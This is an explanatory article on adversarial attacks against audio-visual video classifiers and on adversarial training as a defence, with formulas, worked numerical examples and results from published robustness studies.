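# Adversarial training for audio-visual classifiers, and attacks on timing and cross-modal correlation

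## What is an audio-visual classifier, and how is it attacked?

An audio-visual classifier is a neural network that labels a short video clip using both its sound and its picture. For example, it should label a clip of a dog barking in a garden "dog barking". Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, name two settings for such networks: filters that check videos as people upload them to social media, and home cameras that identify events around the house.

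An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the output wrong. A person would usually not notice the change. Researchers first found such attacks against image classifiers, and later against speech recognition. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, were among the first to attack sound and picture at once. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) surveys the research. Researchers have since attacked larger systems, and *SoundBreak* (2026) describes how changes to the audio alone mislead models that process audio, video and language.

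### From the clip to the label

The classifier receives the barking dog in two modalities (kinds of input), the audio $x_a$ and the visual input $x_v$. Tian and Xu use six seconds of sound at 11,025 samples per second, or 66,150 numbers, and a single video frame from the middle of those six seconds. Each modality passes through its own encoder, a network that reduces the input to a list of numbers called features. Their audio encoder has eight convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the waveform, and their visual encoder is ResNet18, a standard image network. Each encoder outputs 512 features.

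A fusion layer combines the two lists. A last layer turns the result into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The dog clip might get 0.90 for "dog barking" and 0.06 for "baby crying", with the rest spread over other classes. Training reduces a loss, normally the cross-entropy. For one clip, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.90 and 2.3 when it is 0.10.

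Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, write the whole model as

$$F(x_v, x_a; \theta) := f_u\big(f_v(x_v; \theta_v),\ f_a(x_a; \theta_a);\ \theta_u\big)$$

where $f_v$ and $f_a$ are the visual and audio encoders, $f_u$ is the fusion network, and $\theta = (\theta_v, \theta_a, \theta_u)$ collects all the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

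The two most common ways to fuse the feature lists are to add them or to join them end to end (concatenation). The sum $f_a + f_v$ still has 512 numbers, while the concatenated list $[f_a; f_v]$ has 1,024. If the last layer has weight matrix $W$, the scores from the sum are $W f_a + W f_v$, leaving out the constant term. The tenth audio feature and the tenth visual feature share the same weights, so a jump of 3 in either one changes the scores identically. Concatenation gives $W_a f_a + W_v f_v$, with separate weights for each modality, and produces the same scores as the sum when $W_a = W_v$.

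### The usual test sets

Most experiments on these attacks use Kinetics-Sounds, MIT-MUSIC or both. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, built Kinetics-Sounds from Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips that paid annotators had labelled by human action. They kept 34 actions likely to be both visible and audible, such as playing the violin, mowing a lawn and tap dancing, which gave about 19,000 ten-second clips. The soundtracks are noisy. Loud music drowns out the sound of bowling, camera operators talk over the event, and some videos of snow shovelling are set to music.

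The name "Kinetics-Sounds" refers to different sets of clips in different papers, because videos disappear from YouTube and Kinetics itself has dropped classes. *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2020) gives 32 classes. Li and colleagues use 34, with 22,107 training and 1,504 validation clips. Tian and Xu use 15,516 clips in 27 classes, split into 9,309 for training, 3,104 for validation and 3,103 for testing. Zhang and colleagues also use 27 classes, but report "1,551,610 second video clips", a misprint in which "15516 10 second" was run together and given commas. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) lists 19,000 clips and 31 classes. Accuracies from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

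MIT-MUSIC is cleaner and much smaller. In *The Sound of Pixels*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2018) collected 685 YouTube videos of people playing 11 instruments, with 536 solos and 149 duets. Tian and Xu use 520 of the solos and test on 104, so each test video changes their accuracy by almost one percentage point.

### Perturbations and budgets

The attacker adds a perturbation to the input: $\delta_a$ to the audio, $\delta_v$ to the picture. A single-modality attack changes only one of them and a joint attack changes both. Without a limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a violin, so each perturbation has a budget, $\epsilon_a$ or $\epsilon_v$, that caps its size. The usual measure of size is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input:

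$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a, \qquad \|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v$$

The $\ell_\infty$ bound limits how far each sample or pixel value may move but not how many may move, so all 66,150 sound samples can shift by the full $\epsilon_a$. Some papers instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A perturbation that moves every sound sample by 0.06 has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.06 but an $\ell_2$ size of about 15. Li and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, so they permit a different set of changes from Tian and Xu, who use $\ell_\infty$.

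The two budgets are in different units. $\epsilon_v$ is an amount of brightness. Digital pictures commonly store brightness in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004, when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number changes with the scaling. In the best-known demonstration on images, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), one level of an 8-bit image is 0.007 after the network converts the pixel values.

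$\epsilon_a$ is an amount of sound pressure if the encoder takes a waveform. Many audio networks instead take a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment, and $\epsilon_a$ then has a different unit. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) sets a budget of 0.1 on the values of a log-Mel spectrogram, which shows energy on a logarithmic scale in bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Tian and Xu set $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$ both to 0.06 in their defence experiments, but equal budgets do not make the audio and visual changes equally noticeable. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 steps, whereas in a waveform the same number could be faint under a loud bark and obvious in a quiet passage.

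### Finding a harmful perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Random noise within the budget does little harm because its effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can do much more harm, because the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel and sound sample would raise the loss, and how steeply.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the direction. It moves every number by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Tian and Xu apply it to both modalities:

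$$x_a^{adv} = x_a + \epsilon_a \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a} \mathcal{L}(F(x_v, x_a; \theta), y)\big)$$
$$x_v^{adv} = x_v + \epsilon_v \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_v} \mathcal{L}(F(x_v, x_a; \theta), y)\big)$$

Suppose that $\epsilon_v = 0.007$ and $\epsilon_a = 0.002$. One step on three pixel values and one sound sample, with invented gradients, looks like this:

| Input value | Gradient | Change | New value |
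|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixel, 0.500 | +0.8 | +0.007 | 0.507 |
| Dark pixel, 0.200 | −0.003 | −0.007 | 0.193 |
| Nearly white pixel, 0.998 | +0.1 | +0.007 | 1.005, cut to 1.000 |
| Sound sample, −0.100 | −2.1 | −0.002 | −0.102 |

The dark pixel changes as much as the grey one, although its gradient is hundreds of times smaller. The clipping in the third row keeps the picture valid. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same clipping for pixel values from 0 to 255.

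These tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. Each number raises the loss by about its budget times the absolute value of its gradient. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If the average absolute gradient is 0.001, one FGSM step with $\epsilon_v = 0.007$ raises the loss by $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.007 \approx 1.05$. That would lower the dog clip's probability from 0.90 to about 0.31 without any change to the sound. Goodfellow and colleagues make this argument for a linear model, where it is exact, but in a deep network it is an estimate that becomes less accurate as the step gets larger.

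Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack on images. For two modalities, with step sizes $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_v$, each round computes

$$\delta_a \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_a}\Big(\delta_a + \alpha_a \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_a} \mathcal{L}(F(x_v + \delta_v, x_a + \delta_a; \theta), y)\big)\Big)$$
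$$\delta_v \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_v}\Big(\delta_v + \alpha_v \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_v} \mathcal{L}(F(x_v + \delta_v, x_a + \delta_a; \theta), y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ denotes projection, which brings a perturbation back within its budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, projection clips each entry to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. With steps of 0.003, the grey pixel goes from 0.500 to 0.503, then 0.506, then 0.509, which the projection pulls back to 0.507. If the gradient had changed sign after the second step, the pixel would have gone back to 0.503, a correction that FGSM cannot make.

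A joint FGSM attack computes the audio attack and the visual attack on the clean clip, then applies both at once. PGD repeats its steps, so from the second round on, the audio step depends on the changes already made to the picture, and vice versa.

Li and colleagues use a variant that divides the gradient by its norm instead of taking signs. In their joint attack the norm covers both modalities together, so the one with the larger gradients gets the larger share of each step. (Their printed formula subtracts the step. An attack that raises the loss has to add it.)

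The extra steps make the attack stronger. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu's model labels 72.42% of clean test clips correctly. A one-step joint FGSM attack reduces this to 8.18%, and a ten-step joint PGD attack reduces it to 0.77%.

On MIT-MUSIC, fusion by sum and fusion by concatenation both reach 88.46% accuracy on clean videos, but under a joint FGSM attack accuracy falls to 3.85% with the sum and 15.38% with concatenation. Tian and Xu conclude that more mixing of the modalities inside the fusion layer may weaken a model. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin because the difference is between 4 and 16 correct videos, under the weaker of the two attacks.

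### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

Both updates use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers as having little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case.

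A black-box attacker, who lacks the target model's gradient, can attack a surrogate model instead and send the resulting clip to the target. This often works because a perturbation made on one model tends to fool others too, an effect known as attack transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained eight audio-visual models on Kinetics-Sounds with different encoders and fusion layers, and ran FGSM on one of them. The perturbed clips had a success rate of 78.3% on that model and an average of 31.7% on the other seven. In their tests, an iterated version of FGSM transferred worse as the number of steps grew, apparently because the perturbation became too specific to the surrogate.

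In these figures, the attack success rate is the share of attacked clips that the target misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly, so over the same clips the two add up to 100%. If the count includes clips that the model got wrong before the attack, the success rate includes errors that the attack didn't cause. Tian and Xu's model mislabels 27.58% of clean Kinetics-Sounds clips. For a target with a similar error rate, a transfer rate of 31.7% that included those clips would show only a small effect from the attack. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack and its budget, and the same model can score 8.18% under FGSM and 0.77% under PGD.

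### Timing, and the agreement of sound and picture

FGSM and PGD treat a clip as a long list of numbers. A real clip has more structure than that.

Temporal consistency is the similarity of neighbouring moments. In the dog clip, the fur, collar and fence hardly change from one frame to the next, and each bark sounds much like the last. Much of a clip is therefore redundant. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out up to a fifth of the sound and picture along the time axis, their model still classified at least half of the clips correctly. Temporal consistency matters only if a classifier receives several moments. Tian and Xu's model gets only one frame, so its visual input has no timing.

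Cross-modal correlation is the statistical agreement between what is heard and what is seen. Speech usually comes with moving lips, for example, and a violin on screen rarely comes with barking. The sound and image need not be exactly synchronized, and the agreement is far from perfect. Arandjelović and Zisserman trained a network to judge whether a frame and one second of sound came from the same video. On Kinetics-Sounds it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and in informal tests people did only a few percentage points better than the network. Zhang and colleagues built the temporal invariance attack to target timing and the modality misalignment attack to target cross-modal correlation.

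The main defence against all of these attacks is adversarial training, which generates perturbed clips during training and adjusts the parameters until the model labels them correctly. Each update includes an attack, which makes training a min-max problem that takes much more computation than usual.

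## How is adversarial training set up for two inputs?

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst change that the budgets allow. For an audio-visual classifier, the full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_v,x_a,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v,\ \|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_v+\delta_v,\ x_a+\delta_a;\ \theta),\ y\big)\Big]$$

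For a clip with label $y$, the inner maximisation searches all permitted pairs of perturbations for the pair with the highest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over clips and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average.

In practice, training minimises the average over $N$ training clips. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the inner problem then splits into $N$ small problems, because each clip has its own perturbation, which doesn't affect the loss on any other clip.

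The maximum is inside the expectation because the attacker sees each clip before choosing its perturbation, so the barking dog clip and a violin clip get different perturbations. If the maximum were outside, a single perturbation would have to work on every clip, which is a weaker attack.

Zhang and colleagues give a shorter version of this min-max problem that omits the label, the expectation and the budgets. Taken literally, it describes one unlabelled clip and an attacker with no limits. It is probably shorthand, because their formula for the attack includes the label and both budgets.

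### Where the objective comes from

Mądry and colleagues made this form of adversarial training standard for images. They trace it to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case, and from there to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on minimising the maximum risk. Two other groups had trained image classifiers on versions of the min-max problem in 2015, but with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to solve the inner maximisation and showed that earlier attacks and defences fit the same formula. FGSM, for example, attempts the inner maximisation in one step.

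Their formula has one input and one set of permitted changes. It applies to two modalities without new theory, because the sound and the picture can be joined into one list of numbers. The permitted set then contains every pair $(\delta_v, \delta_a)$ of changes to the picture and the sound in which each change is within its own budget. A larger change to the sound therefore does not reduce how much the attacker can change the picture.

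The two inputs can also share one budget. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider an attack that splits a total budget between the modalities. They perturb the encoded features rather than the raw inputs and measure each change relative to the size of the features, which makes the modalities comparable. Sharing a budget is harder with raw inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) train detectors for self-driving cars on camera images and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Their training budgets are 2 units of pixel intensity for the images and 0.3 metres for the lidar, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

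### What a low worst-case loss would prove

If the cross-entropy is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the classifier predicts it. If the true maximum loss for the dog clip is 0.5, then no permitted pair of perturbations makes the classifier mislabel the clip. But PGD may not find the maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

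The cross-entropy is also only a stand-in for the attacker's goal of a wrong label. Training needs a stand-in because the number of errors doesn't change under tiny adjustments, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the perturbation with the highest loss doesn't always change the label, even when another one would. Suppose perturbation A gives the dog clip probabilities of 0.40 for "dog barking", 0.35 for "baby crying" and 0.25 for "playing violin", while perturbation B gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Only B changes the label, but the inner maximisation selects A because its loss is higher, at 0.92 against 0.80.

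In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to the setup in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the model minimizes. They say algorithms based on this setup have not produced enough robustness.

### One training step

Suppose the budgets are again $\epsilon_v = 0.007$ and $\epsilon_a = 0.002$. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels, so each step was a quarter of the budget. The same ratio gives $\alpha_v = 0.00175$ and $\alpha_a = 0.0005$ here. One training step then goes as follows:

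1. Draw a batch $B$ of labelled clips.
2. For each clip, fill $\delta_v$ with random numbers between $-\epsilon_v$ and $\epsilon_v$, and $\delta_a$ with random numbers between $-\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_a$.
3. Run the perturbed clip through the model and compute the loss. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the picture and the sound.
4. Add $\alpha_v$ times the sign of the picture gradient to $\delta_v$, and $\alpha_a$ times the sign of the sound gradient to $\delta_a$.
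5. Project each perturbation back within its budget, and clip the perturbed picture and sound to their valid ranges.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken all its steps.
7. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the parameters, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x_v,x_a,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_v+\delta_v,\ x_a+\delta_a;\ \theta),\ y\big)$$

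The last step updates the visual encoder, the audio encoder and the fusion layer together. Steps 3 to 5 account for most of the computation, since every repetition needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

Cevher shows in *Mathematics of Data* (2024) that projection for an $\ell_\infty$ budget is clipping. Clipping acts on each number independently, so projecting the sound and the picture separately gives the same result as projecting them as one joined list.

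The step sizes differ because the perturbation budgets differ. If both modalities used a step of 0.00175, one step would move a sound sample from the middle of its allowed range almost to the limit. The audio attack would then jump between extremes and lose the small corrections that make PGD better than FGSM.

The random start varies the attacks. Mądry and colleagues use only one random start per example in each batch, because the example gets a new one the next time it comes up in training.

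Adversarial training can fail if the inner search is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR10 network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones, because it had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. The same architecture trained with PGD classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

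Zhang, Liang and colleagues use ten-step PGD for their audio-visual baseline. The algorithm that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print takes a single step from a random start, and it goes through the modalities one at a time. The gradient for the second modality therefore already reflects the change to the first, whereas in step 4 above both gradients come from the same perturbed clip. (Their printed parameter update adds the gradient. Lowering the loss requires subtracting it.)

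### Danskin's theorem

Step 7 treats the perturbations as fixed, although the attack would have found slightly different ones if the parameters $\theta$ were slightly different. The gradient of the worst-case loss might seem to need a term for this dependence, which would require differentiating through the whole attack.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which the extra term vanishes. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss on one clip, with $\delta = (\delta_v, \delta_a)$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$ for its worst-case loss over the permitted set $S$. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$, and that this gradient varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

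$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

A toy example is $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ with $|\delta| \le 1$. At $\theta = 0.6$ the worst perturbation is $\delta^* = 0.6$. For $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 the worst-case value is $\theta^2/2$, which has slope 0.6 at $\theta = 0.6$. Holding $\delta$ at 0.6 and differentiating $g$ with respect to $\theta$ also gives 0.6. The slopes match because $g$ is flat in $\delta$ at its peak, so the small shift in $\delta^*$ as $\theta$ changes has no first-order effect.

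The two budgets define a closed and bounded set, so that condition holds. Many deep networks break the smoothness condition because they contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless in practice because the kinks take up a negligible part of the space and training should never land exactly on one.

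A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima and may miss the global one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, though this is a much weaker guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the global maximum.

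The best evidence that PGD finds near-worst-case perturbations is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found many different local maxima, with very similar losses and no outliers. They tested only small images, and the losses may vary more between maxima when sound and picture are perturbed together.

### When two perturbations tie

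The theorem gives a single gradient only if exactly one perturbation maximises the loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that, even without this condition, a step against the gradient at any maximising perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample, published in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, in which the step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

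Suppose an audio-visual model has two parameters, a weight on the sound and a weight on the picture, and two perturbations tie for the worst loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is $(2, -1)$ for the perturbation that changes the sound and $(-1, 2)$ for the one that changes the picture.

If PGD returns the sound attack and the learning rate is 0.01, the update changes the weights by $(-0.02, +0.01)$. To first order, the loss under the sound attack falls by 0.05, but the loss under the picture attack rises by 0.04, so the worst case is 0.04 higher. The model now relies less on the sound and more on the picture, which the other attack targets. A smaller learning rate reduces the rise but does not remove it. At a rate of 0.01, a step against the average of the two gradients, $(0.5, 0.5)$, would lower both losses by 0.005.

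Latorre and colleagues propose an update of that sort. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as collecting several adversarial examples and looking for the weighted average of their gradients with the smallest norm, which in this case is the plain average. On CIFAR10, the method gained robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a rescaling of values between layers), and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

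Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may also fail to converge if the attacker and the model take turns making their best response, even when the model is a linear classifier. So the main argument for adversarial training is that it tends to work in practice. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell consistently.

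### Mixing in clean clips

Under the min-max objective, the attacked version of each clip replaces the clean one. Another option is to train on both, with a share $c$ of the weight on the clean clip:

$$c\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_v, x_a;\theta), y\big) + (1-c)\max_{\delta_v,\delta_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_v+\delta_v, x_a+\delta_a;\theta), y\big)$$

The budgets are the same as before. Setting $c = 0$ gives the min-max objective and $c = 1$ gives ordinary training. If the dog clip has a loss of 0.1 when clean and 2.3 when attacked, $c = 0.5$ gives a combined loss of 1.2.

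In theory, the clean term is redundant. A perturbation of zero is always permitted, so the worst-case loss can't be lower than the clean loss, and a model that classifies every attacked clip correctly also classifies the clean ones correctly. But training rarely gets the worst-case loss close to zero, and the model loses clean accuracy. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that of a smaller network from 92.7% to 79.4%. Some networks with very little capacity ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training had worked on them. Mixing in clean clips can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it trains the model less strongly to resist attacks.

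### Attacking one modality or both

Single-modality training perturbs only the sound or only the picture and keeps the other perturbation at zero. Joint training perturbs both at once. Alternating training could attack the sound in one batch and the picture in the next, which over many batches minimises the average of the two single-modality losses. (This differs from the loop of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, which updates the modalities in turn but keeps all the changes, so the final attack is joint.)

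For any clip, let $L_a$, $L_v$ and $L_{joint}$ be the true worst-case losses under an attack on the sound, on the picture and on both. A joint attacker can always leave one modality alone, so

$$L_{joint} \ \ge\ \max(L_a, L_v) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}(L_a + L_v)$$

A low joint loss therefore guarantees that both single-modality losses are low. The reverse is false, as a linear classifier shows.

Suppose the classifier only distinguishes "dog barking" from "baby crying". It computes the score $w_a \cdot x_a + w_v \cdot x_v + b$ and outputs "dog barking" if the score is positive. The dog clip scores 1.0, which is its margin. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every input number by the full budget against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\epsilon_a\|w_a\|_1$ through the sound and $\epsilon_v\|w_v\|_1$ through the picture, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the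 absolute weights. Let $\|w_a\|_1 = 4$, $\|w_v\|_1 = 20$ and both budgets be 0.045. For two classes, the cross-entropy at margin $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$.

| Attack | Removed from the margin | Margin left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Sound only | 0.045 × 4 = 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Picture only | 0.045 × 20 = 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.18 + 0.90 = 1.08 | −0.08 | 0.73 |

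The classifier labels this clip correctly under either attack alone but misclassifies it under both together. With alternating training, the average loss measured on this clip would be 0.50, with no misclassification observed.

Picture-only training would continue from here, because the loss of 0.64 can still fall. But it could lower the loss without making the model more robust to the joint attack. Suppose it halves $\|w_v\|_1$ to 10 while $\|w_a\|_1$ grows to 14, and the clean margin stays at 1.0. The picture attack now removes only 0.45 from the margin, but the joint attack still removes $0.63 + 0.45 = 1.08$. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect with real detectors, where training against attacks on one sensor made the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

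Joint training of this linear model doesn't need PGD because the worst-case margin has an exact formula, $1.0 - \epsilon_a\|w_a\|_1 - \epsilon_v\|w_v\|_1$. With the original weights, the clip is safe from a joint attack only if $4\epsilon_a + 20\epsilon_v < 1$. Testing each modality alone gives the looser conditions $\epsilon_a < 0.25$ and $\epsilon_v < 0.05$. If the two budgets are equal, the joint attack succeeds once they reach about 0.042, while the picture attack needs 0.05. Between those values, the clip passes both single-modality tests but fails the joint one.

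### When the changes multiply

In the linear model, the damage from the two attacks adds up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues obtain a similar sum for deep networks as a first-order approximation, in which each modality contributes its perturbation size times the norm of its gradient. For models that sum or concatenate the features and then apply one linear layer, the effects on each class score add exactly, even if the encoders are deep, because the sound doesn't change how the score responds to the picture.

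Other fusion layers let one modality scale the other. Take the simplest case, in which the score for a wrong class is the product $a \cdot v$ of one audio feature and one visual feature. Both features equal 1 on the clean clip, the attacker can move each by up to 0.2, and the label flips if the score exceeds 1.42. (These are limits on the features. In a real attack, the input budgets and the encoders would determine how far each feature can move.)

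Changing the audio feature alone gives $1.2 \times 1 = 1.20$, and changing the visual feature alone gives the same. Each attack raises the score by 0.20, so adding the two increases predicts 1.40, just below the threshold. But the joint attack gives $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$, and the label flips. In general,

$$(a+\Delta_a)(v+\Delta_v) = av + v\Delta_a + a\Delta_v + \Delta_a\Delta_v$$

and the last term, here $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, exists only if both features change. Gradients at the clean clip don't include it. After the audio feature has moved to 1.2, however, the gradient for the visual feature is 1.2 instead of 1.0, and an attack that recomputes its gradients picks this up.

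The interaction can also help the defender. If $a \cdot v$ were the score of the correct class, the attacker would want to lower it. Adding the two separate effects would give a score of 0.60, but the joint attack lowers it only to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

The gap between single and joint attacks is widest when both features start at zero. Changing only one feature leaves the product at zero, so single-modality training would have no effective attacks to train on. Both gradients are also zero, so a joint attack that started from the clean clip would never move, which is another reason for the random start. Moving both features to $+0.2$ or both to $-0.2$ raises the score to 0.04. Because these two perturbations tie for the worst, Danskin's theorem does not give a single gradient for the update.

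## Does a second modality make a classifier harder to fool?

Suppose an attacker changes the picture of the barking dog so that an image classifier labels it a violin. The soundtrack still contains barking, so a model that also uses the audio should recover the right label. People often rely on another sense in this way when one is unreliable, but combining senses can also mislead them. In the McGurk effect, which inspired Tian and Xu to run their tests, someone hears one speech sound while watching lips form another, and perceives a third.

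Whether the second modality helps depends on which single-modality model is the baseline. In most experiments that attack the picture, a model that fuses both modalities does better than a picture-only model but worse than a sound-only model, which the attack doesn't affect.

### Early tests on small models

In 2021, Tian and Xu trained fused, sound-only and picture-only classifiers on clean clips, without adversarial training. They attacked them with FGSM, ten-step PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which follows a running average of past gradients. Besides MIT-MUSIC and Kinetics-Sounds they used AVE, a set of 4,143 videos in 28 event categories. These are the accuracies (%) under PGD, next to those of the single-modality models on clean clips:

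| Test set | Fused, clean | Fused, sound attacked | Fused, picture attacked | Fused, both attacked | Sound-only, clean | Picture-only, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 88.46 | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 59.62 | 81.73 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 72.42 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 35.99 | 66.08 |
| AVE | 70.40 | 20.15 | 11.44 | 1.99 | 29.85 | 65.17 |

Fusion improves accuracy on clean clips in all three datasets. But when an attack changes only one modality, the unchanged one does not keep the fused model accurate. When PGD changes only the sound of the MIT-MUSIC clips, the fused model labels 14 of the 104 test videos correctly, while the picture-only model labels 85 correctly.

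The AVE figures are for budgets of 0.06. The budgets for MIT-MUSIC and Kinetics-Sounds are less clear, because the paper reports two different results for the same undefended model under FGSM. The model's accuracy on MIT-MUSIC when only the picture is attacked is 25.00% in the main results and 45.19% in the defence experiments, where both budgets are 0.06. The joint attack gives 15.38% in both places, so the single-modality attacks in the main results probably had a larger budget. The finding holds either way, because at 0.06 MIM on the sound alone still lowers the fused model's accuracy to 20.19% on MIT-MUSIC and 11.18% on Kinetics-Sounds, far below that of the picture-only model on clean clips.

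Tian and Xu also varied the perturbation budget between 0 and about 0.012, and the fused model fell behind the clean single-modality model only as the perturbations grew.

The comparison with single-modality models that are themselves under attack is kinder to fusion. These are accuracies (%) under MIM with budgets of 0.06:

| Test set | Sound attacked: fused | Sound attacked: sound-only | Picture attacked: fused | Picture attacked: picture-only | Both attacked: fused |
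|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 20.19 | 0.00 | 16.35 | 11.54 | 0.00 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 11.18 | 0.10 | 9.63 | 5.77 | 0.32 |
| AVE | 15.17 | 0.00 | 10.20 | 5.22 | 0.25 |

Adding a clean modality helps a little if the attacker can reach only the other one, as Wang and colleagues also found for cameras and lidar. If the attacker can reach both, the picture-only model is more robust than the fused one on every dataset, with one exception. On MIT-MUSIC under a joint FGSM attack, Tian and Xu's fused model scored 15.38% and their picture-only model 11.54%. They took this as a sign that one corrupted modality can still help the other, but the difference is four videos, and it reverses under MIM.

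### Why the clean modality gets outvoted

A model that concatenates its features and applies one linear layer adds up the evidence from the two modalities. Suppose the sound contributes 1 to the dog clip's margin and the picture contributes 3. If an attack lowers the picture's contribution to −4, the total falls to −3 and the model gives the wrong label, even though the sound still favors the correct one. The fusion layer doesn't limit how much one modality can change the total. Ordinary training doesn't teach the model to discount a modality in such cases, because the sound and picture in clean clips seldom contradict each other so strongly.

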